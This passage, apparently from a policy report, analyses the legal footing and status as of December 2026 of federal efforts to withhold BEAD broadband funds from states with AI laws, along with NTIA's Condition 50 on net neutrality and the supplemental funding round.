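- the Assistant Secretary refused to review the record or committed other misbehavior that harmed a party's rights.

The list does not include an honest mistake about the limits of NTIA's power. The grounds closely resemble those on which federal courts can set aside an arbitration award, except that the arbitration statute also covers arbitrators who "exceeded their powers". The administration could argue that Congress left that ground out of the BEAD statute on purpose.

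McGrail suggests that states could respond that a decision beyond NTIA's authority is not one "made under this section", so the limits on review do not apply. But the Supreme Court described this kind of claim as narrow in *NRC v. Texas* (2025), and rejected it where Congress had provided another route to court. States would have to persuade a judge that review limited to corruption and misconduct is not a real alternative. They may do better with constitutional claims, because courts are especially reluctant to assume that Congress has barred those.

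States might instead challenge the Commerce Department's list of onerous AI laws. The exemption covers decisions that the Assistant Secretary makes under the BEAD statute, while the Secretary of Commerce is to publish the list under an executive order. But a court could decide that the list has no legal effect until NTIA uses it to deny money.

Until there is a Commerce list and an NTIA notice, no state can show that it has lost money under section 5(a). The order also excludes states only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", so government lawyers can argue that the order itself requires nothing illegal.

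*New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), a law-firm analysis, predicted that states would litigate if the Justice Department sued them or agencies tried to override their laws. In *Legal Analysis of Leaked Draft AI Preemption Executive Order*, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen had already objected that the draft pursued outcomes Congress had not authorized. Route Fifty's *Trump AI preemption order likely to face legal challenges* (2025) reported that the threat to BEAD funding had angered state lawmakers who were counting on the money for projects.

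The attorneys general formally objected in December 2025 to a different part of the federal effort, a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) inquiry into whether it could use its own powers to override state AI laws. Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser led a bipartisan group of 22 states and the District of Columbia in opposing the idea, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Legal Hurdles Await Trump's AI Executive Order*. California's Rob Bonta also signed a letter to the FCC, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). Neither objection was a lawsuit over BEAD. In late January 2026, Broadband Breakfast still described a suit by Colorado or other states as a possibility, and no suit over section 5(a) has come to light since.

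### Condition 50

NTIA has already used BEAD money to restrict one kind of state law. On November 18, 2025, the day it approved the first restructured plans, NTIA (2025) issued new grant terms. Under Condition 50, a state that accepts a BEAD grant must agree not to enforce net neutrality rules, or any rule that "directly or indirectly" regulates broadband rates and terms, against the providers it funds. The agreement also covers the providers' affiliates and applies throughout the state, including places without BEAD-funded networks.

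The restriction lasts until the federal government's interest in the provider's project ends, ten years after the year in which the subgrant closes. Providers have up to four years to build. Van Schewick (2026), a Stanford law professor and critic of the condition, adds the two periods to get 14 years in *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections*, and notes that a state also could not enforce new rules adopted during that time.

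States must repeat the promise in their contracts with providers. NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees Protect Your Rights* (2026) tells providers that this term gives them "an enforceable contractual right", so a company could use its contract to resist state enforcement.

NTIA bases Condition 50 on subsection (i) of the BEAD statute, which lets the agency issue guidance to ensure that projects finish in a "timely and effective manner". It argues that price and net neutrality rules discourage investment and raise costs, and cites research that links net neutrality rules to lower fiber investment in developed countries. NTIA says the restriction has to apply statewide because a provider that loses money elsewhere might default on its BEAD projects.

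NTIA also points out that Congress barred the agency from regulating broadband rates, and argues that letting states regulate them would contradict Congress's intent. This is weak support for the condition because a limit on a federal agency does not imply a limit on the states, and the same statute requires each state to define the low-cost plan that its funded providers must offer. The statute also requires states to choose providers capable of complying with "all applicable Federal, State, and local laws", which is hard to reconcile with suspending some of those laws for the same providers.

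Under Condition 50, California could no longer enforce the $20-a-month plan for low-income customers that state regulators required when they approved Verizon's purchase of Frontier. An estimated 5.8 million households qualify for the plan. About 69 percent of the state's BEAD funding goes to Verizon and four other large companies, including Comcast and AT&T, according to van Schewick.

Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for net neutrality, estimates the total cost to Californians at $5 billion to $16 billion, Community Networks reports. The upper figure covers costs through 2040. The estimate comes from an opponent of the condition, but even its low end is more than three times the $1.4 billion grant.

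Van Schewick urged California to challenge the condition in court before accepting the money. Neenan reported on November 3, 2026, that the state had accepted it without first suing. California was the last state to accept BEAD funding (Johnson 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*).

The Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026) summarizes the CPUC's November 2 letter of objections and NTIA's response. The CPUC wrote that it could not waive its legal duties or bind other California enforcement agencies, and that it would sign contracts with providers only if the two sides resolved their disagreements. NTIA replied that the award terms "constitute the entire agreement". In van Schewick's view, the letter preserves California's legal arguments but does not change the terms. California can keep providers from gaining contractual rights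 against it by delaying the contracts, but this also delays construction.

New York has taken a similar position. It signed its BEAD agreement despite its law capping broadband prices for low-income households. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners* reports that the state's broadband office still expects providers to follow that law.

Condition 50 is a warning to states with AI laws that NTIA may be able to influence state policy without winning in court. The sponsor of a proposed price cap in California withdrew it after NTIA officials said it would endanger the state's entire allocation, according to Community Networks' *Withholding BEAD Funds Because of State Affordability Laws On Shaky Legal Ground*. A legislature could drop an AI bill for the same reason.

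Condition 50 is a much weaker legal precedent for the AI condition. NTIA justified it by citing laws that "specifically target broadband internet service", which impose costs directly on the companies building BEAD networks. AI laws mostly apply to other companies, and would affect a rural provider only if the disputed theory about demand is correct. Condition 50 also lets states keep their laws and enforce them against providers without BEAD funding, while section 5(a) penalizes a state for having a listed AI law at all.

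NTIA could also try to base its AI notice on subsection (i). It would then have to show that state AI laws prevent providers from finishing BEAD projects on time, although it has already approved construction plans in states with such laws. A ruling upholding Condition 50 would help NTIA only partly, by accepting that it can consider a provider's finances outside BEAD areas. If a court held that NTIA cannot attach conditions on state broadband laws, the AI condition would be very hard to defend.

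## The overdue guidance and the responses to it

NTIA missed the March 2026 deadline for its AI Policy Notice, and until it issues the notice, no state can find out whether its AI laws will cost it money. NTIA has also postponed guidance on how states may spend remaining funds on anything except construction. Because it postponed both at once, states without AI laws have waited as long as those with them, such as California.

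### From assurance to postponement

On December 2, 2025, nine days before Trump signed the order, Roth said NTIA was "operating under the assumption" that states would get to use their savings. She promised guidance in early 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Approves 9 BEAD Plans, Promises Early 2026 Guidance on Non-Deployment Funds* (2025).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further in February 2026. Under pressure from Senator Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, he told a Senate appropriations hearing that he would not rescind the money, according to Community Networks' *BEAD ‘Non-Deployment’ Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays*. *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* (2026), from the government-affairs consultancy Stateside, describes a broader assurance that states would keep and use the funds. On either account, Lutnick was mainly ruling out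 returning the money to the Treasury. Commerce could keep that promise and still deny California its share, because the BEAD statute sends a state's unused money to other states.

NTIA held three listening sessions that month on how to use the savings. More than 1,700 people attended, 175 spoke, and NTIA received 188 written comments, according to StateScoop's *NTIA delays releasing guidance on how states can use ‘nondeployment’ BEAD funds* (2026). Roth later singled out faster permitting, workforce training, better public safety communications, and a "clean up" of locations that still lacked service. Participants had also discussed digital literacy, access to devices and affordability, Roll Call reported. Those topics are closer to what states had planned before the 2025 restructuring.

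A group of 164 state legislators had already written to Commerce in December 2025, asking it to release the full allocations. They called non-deployment spending "central to BEAD's mission" and listed uses including telehealth, cybersecurity, pole attachments and "building AI infrastructure". Some of the legislators therefore wanted to spend part of the money on the industry that the order is meant to help. The Benton Institute for Broadband & Society, a nonprofit research group, warned NTIA against paying for things that private companies could do at a profit.

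On March 6, five days before the guidance was due, Roth postponed it without giving a new date. She cited "an extraordinary level of interest and feedback" and said NTIA needed time to review the comments. She also wanted to hear from state broadband officials, who were coming to Washington the following week, about how the ideas would work in practice.

Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported that the postponement also covered which states might be ineligible. Roth's reasons explain that part of the delay poorly. Comments about 911 systems and permitting offices could help NTIA decide what to fund, but not which state AI laws were onerous. NTIA needed the Commerce Department's list for that, and the department has not released it either.

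### Roth's testimony in June

Roth next faced questions about the money on June 30, at a hearing of the House subcommittee on communications and technology. Its chair, Richard Hudson, a North Carolina Republican, asked about the delay. Roth said the guidance would come "this summer" and that NTIA was "proceeding cautiously" so that the remaining funds would produce measurable results without duplicating other programs or distorting the market.

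Doris Matsui of California, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked Roth about the AI condition. According to Roll Call, Roth replied that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship" but that NTIA had made "no final decision" on the policy notice. Roth declined to "prejudge outcomes" and promised that the result would "comply with the law".

Her answer left NTIA considerable discretion. The order excludes listed states only as far as federal law allows, so an official who concluded that the BEAD statute allows no such exclusion could comply with both the order and the law without excluding any state. Roth's testimony does not show that she had reached that conclusion. Her remark about a symbiotic relationship suggests the opposite, since the administration's legal case depends on a link between AI policy and broadband.

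### The supplemental deployment round

NTIA issued its only guidance that summer on September 3, when it announced the supplemental deployment round and left other uses of the money for "subsequent guidance". The next day the agency said more non-deployment guidance was not coming right away, Neenan reported.

Locations can qualify in three main ways, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Nation’s Largest Broadband Grant Program Launches Second Funding Round* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the notice:

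- A provider had promised service under another federal or state grant and then defaulted.
- A provider had claimed to serve the location, perhaps wrongly, and so kept it off the 2025 list.
- Newer federal maps show a location without service that the Final Proposals missed.

The firm read the notice as covering only unserved locations, so a house with a 50-megabit connection, which counts as underserved, would not qualify. Schools, libraries and clinics also appear to be left out.

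Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) sets out the stages of the process and their deadlines.

| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| State reviews NTIA's list of locations | 30 days |
| State publishes its revised list | 7 days |
| Providers, local governments and nonprofits file challenges | 30 days |
| State decides the challenges | 30 days |
| NTIA approves the list and caps the state's funding | None reported |
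| State runs the bidding | 90 days |
| NTIA reviews the state's plan | 90 days |

The stages with deadlines add up to 277 days, or about nine months. Challengers can only remove locations from the list. They must show that a provider already offers at least 100 megabits per second down and 20 up, or will within a year.

NTIA will also limit how much each state can spend:

Cap = average deployment cost per location in the state's Final Proposal × number of newly eligible locations

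California's approved plan, for example, spends $1.415 billion on about 269,000 locations, an average of roughly $5,250. Satellite awards lower that average. The plan's wired and ground-based wireless projects average about $6,800 per location, so a company offering to build fiber to the new locations would have less money per location than the typical winner in 2025. The new locations may also be among the most remote. A state can ask for more but must show "extraordinary circumstances". POTs and PANs' *Starlink Walks Away from BEAD* (2026), by the broadband consultant Doug Dawson, predicts that few providers will bid except for locations next to networks they are already building.

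The cap also affects how much money the AI condition could apply to. Across all the Final Proposals, deployment costs an average of about $4,800 per location. NTIA estimated in October that up to 1 million locations might need funding (Keith, 2026, *NTIA Estimates Up to 1 Million Locations May Need Broadband Funding*). At the national average, the round would cost around $4.8 billion, or about $2.3 billion if the total is closer to the 477,000 locations in NTIA's slide deck. Michael Santorelli estimates $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, assuming roughly 1.1 million locations, according to StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds*. Costs would reach that range only if NTIA granted many waivers or the new locations were concentrated in expensive states. Otherwise, some $16 billion to $19 billion would be left for other uses, and the AI condition could apply to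 all of it even if the condition does not cover construction.

The round started late. NTIA was supposed to send each state its list of eligible locations on September 3, but the lists were still tentative later that month. In early October the agency was waiting for new coverage data from the Federal Communications Commission (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA Still Finalizing Eligible Locations for New BEAD Round*). States had their lists by November 12, with about three months to hear and decide challenges (Neenan, 2026, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*). If each later stage takes all the time allowed, NTIA will approve the new projects in August 2027 at the earliest, and it may not know the round's likely cost until February or March.

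### Whether states with AI laws can take part

NTIA seems to have left AI laws out of the September notice. Maynard Nexsen's stage-by-stage analysis lists no AI condition, and Broadband Breakfast treated the exclusion of states with onerous laws as a matter for the later guidance. There have been no reports of NTIA withholding a location list from a state because of its laws. So for now, California and New York can prepare for the round on the same terms as other states.

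That does not guarantee them the money. Section 5(a) of the order may also cover the money for this round, and a state receives nothing until NTIA approves its plan at the end. NTIA also reserved the right to reject plans that violate its policies. If it issued the AI Policy Notice in the spring of 2027, it could try to apply the new conditions to states that had already finished their bidding. Such a state would have a strong complaint about fair notice, but the courts might not be willing to hear it.

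### What Congress and the states want

Republicans in Congress have mostly argued about what the money should buy. In March, Senators Deb Fischer of Nebraska, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Susan Collins of Maine asked NTIA for another deployment round. In September, Fischer thanked the agency for having "answered our call", then said she would work to open the rest of the money to other uses, such as precision agriculture, which relies on connected farm equipment. Nebraska has an unusual amount to gain. Fierce Network reported that the state's approved plan spends only about $44.5 million and leaves around $340 million. Hudson, the House subcommittee chair, favors upgrading emergency call centers to Next Generation 911, an internet-based system. Roth and USTelecom, a trade association for internet providers, have also supported that idea.

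None of these requests directly challenges the AI condition. But they give Republican senators a reason to want the guidance soon, and a long fight over state AI laws could delay it.

Democrats have attacked the condition itself. Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, wrote to NTIA on March 10 that executive orders "do not supersede federal law" and do not let the agency impound money that Congress appropriated, either nationally or for individual states. He warned of years of litigation. Matsui made a similar argument at the June hearing, saying that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". She co-sponsors a bill to repeal the order. The bill would need President Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override a veto, so it serves mainly as a statement of opposition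 while he is in office.

The broadest appeal came in September, after the supplemental round had met one of the Republicans' demands. Collins and Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, led a letter urging Lutnick and Roth to release the guidance on non-deployment funds. Keith lists four other signers: Angus King, a Maine independent; Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican; and the Democrats Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada and Mark Warner of Virginia. Collins had also signed the March letter, so another round of construction had evidently not satisfied her. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had noted the missing guidance in a report at the start of September.

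State broadband offices welcomed the chance to reach more homes but had mixed feelings about the notice. Later in September, Saxena (2026) reported in *Four State Broadband Directors Say BEAD's 'True-Up' Round Won't Finish the Job* that directors in four states did not expect the round to be enough. Washington State pointed to roughly 1,000 underserved locations it could not include. Santorelli, director of the Advanced Communications Law and Policy Institute, raised the same objection in Broadband Breakfast's *About 1 Million BEAD-Eligible Locations Remain, Researchers Say*, asking why NTIA would "stop at unserved" if it wanted to close the digital divide "once and for all".

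### Starlink's surrendered awards

In late November, the amount of uncommitted money looked likely to grow. SpaceX, which had won awards across the country for its Starlink satellite service, offered to give up all of its BEAD money and serve the same locations at no cost. Neenan (2026), in *SpaceX Declines BEAD Winnings, Wants to Serve Locations at No Cost*, puts the sum at about $738 million, while Hearn (2026), in *Starlink Giving Up All BEAD Money But Keeping Locations in States*, gives roughly $636 million. Hearn gave a figure of $660 million a day later.

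SpaceX had objected to state contracts since January. It makes and launches its own satellites, so it has few of the invoices states wanted to see. It also refused to pay for a replacement provider if it defaulted, because a ground-based network could cost many times more than its award. An NTIA official blamed states for adding requirements not in the federal rules, and one state official agreed with NTIA's account of the disputes.

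On November 23 NTIA told states they could either sign a model agreement that keeps the service and testing requirements but drops the financial ones, or find another provider at a "comparable" cost. According to Dawson, Starlink would supply a free receiver, while customers would pay for shipping and install it themselves. Locations under the agreement would count as served and would be closed to other federal grants until ten years after the BEAD construction period ends. That protection from subsidized competitors helps explain why SpaceX would forgo so much money. The Fiber Broadband Association wants NTIA to reopen the locations to competition instead, as Hearn (2026) reported in *FBA Urges NTIA to Reopen Starlink BEAD Locations to Competition*.

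Dawson thinks most states will have to sign. Starlink's awards are often around $1,000 per location, and few other companies could offer service for that amount.

It is less clear whether the money then joins the remaining funds. NTIA has said the money could go to "other priorities", which the agency would choose, while Dawson assumes it will return to the non-deployment pool. Roth described it as a potential saving for taxpayers, the same language NTIA uses for the existing $21 billion. Under the BEAD statute, however, the money is part of each state's allocation. NTIA can move it to other states only through the reallocation formula, and a state could fairly object if the agency tried to spend it on its own priorities.

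If every state signed and all the money went back into the pool, the total would rise by only 3 or 4 percent. The change could matter more for a state with AI laws, because the AI condition does not apply to approved construction awards but could apply to the same dollars once they become remaining funds. California's plan has $76.6 million in satellite awards. Any part of that awarded to Starlink could become remaining funds, adding to the $449 million already exposed to the condition.

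### The position in December 2026

No AI Policy Notice was known to have been issued by early December 2026, nine months after the deadline. There were also no reports that NTIA had declared any state ineligible or that Congress or the White House had changed section 5(a). Stateside wrote after the final approvals that it was still unclear how Commerce would enforce the condition.

There is also no sign so far that the threat has changed any state's AI laws. Colorado repealed its law on algorithmic discrimination, but no evidence has surfaced that BEAD money was the reason. The Illinois legislature passed a bill on advanced AI models while NTIA was still holding the state's construction plan, and the bill became law with at least $169 million in leftover funds at stake. The money may have discouraged proposals that never reached a vote, which would be hard to detect from outside. The one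 documented retreat under pressure from NTIA involved California's proposed cap on broadband prices, which was unrelated to AI.
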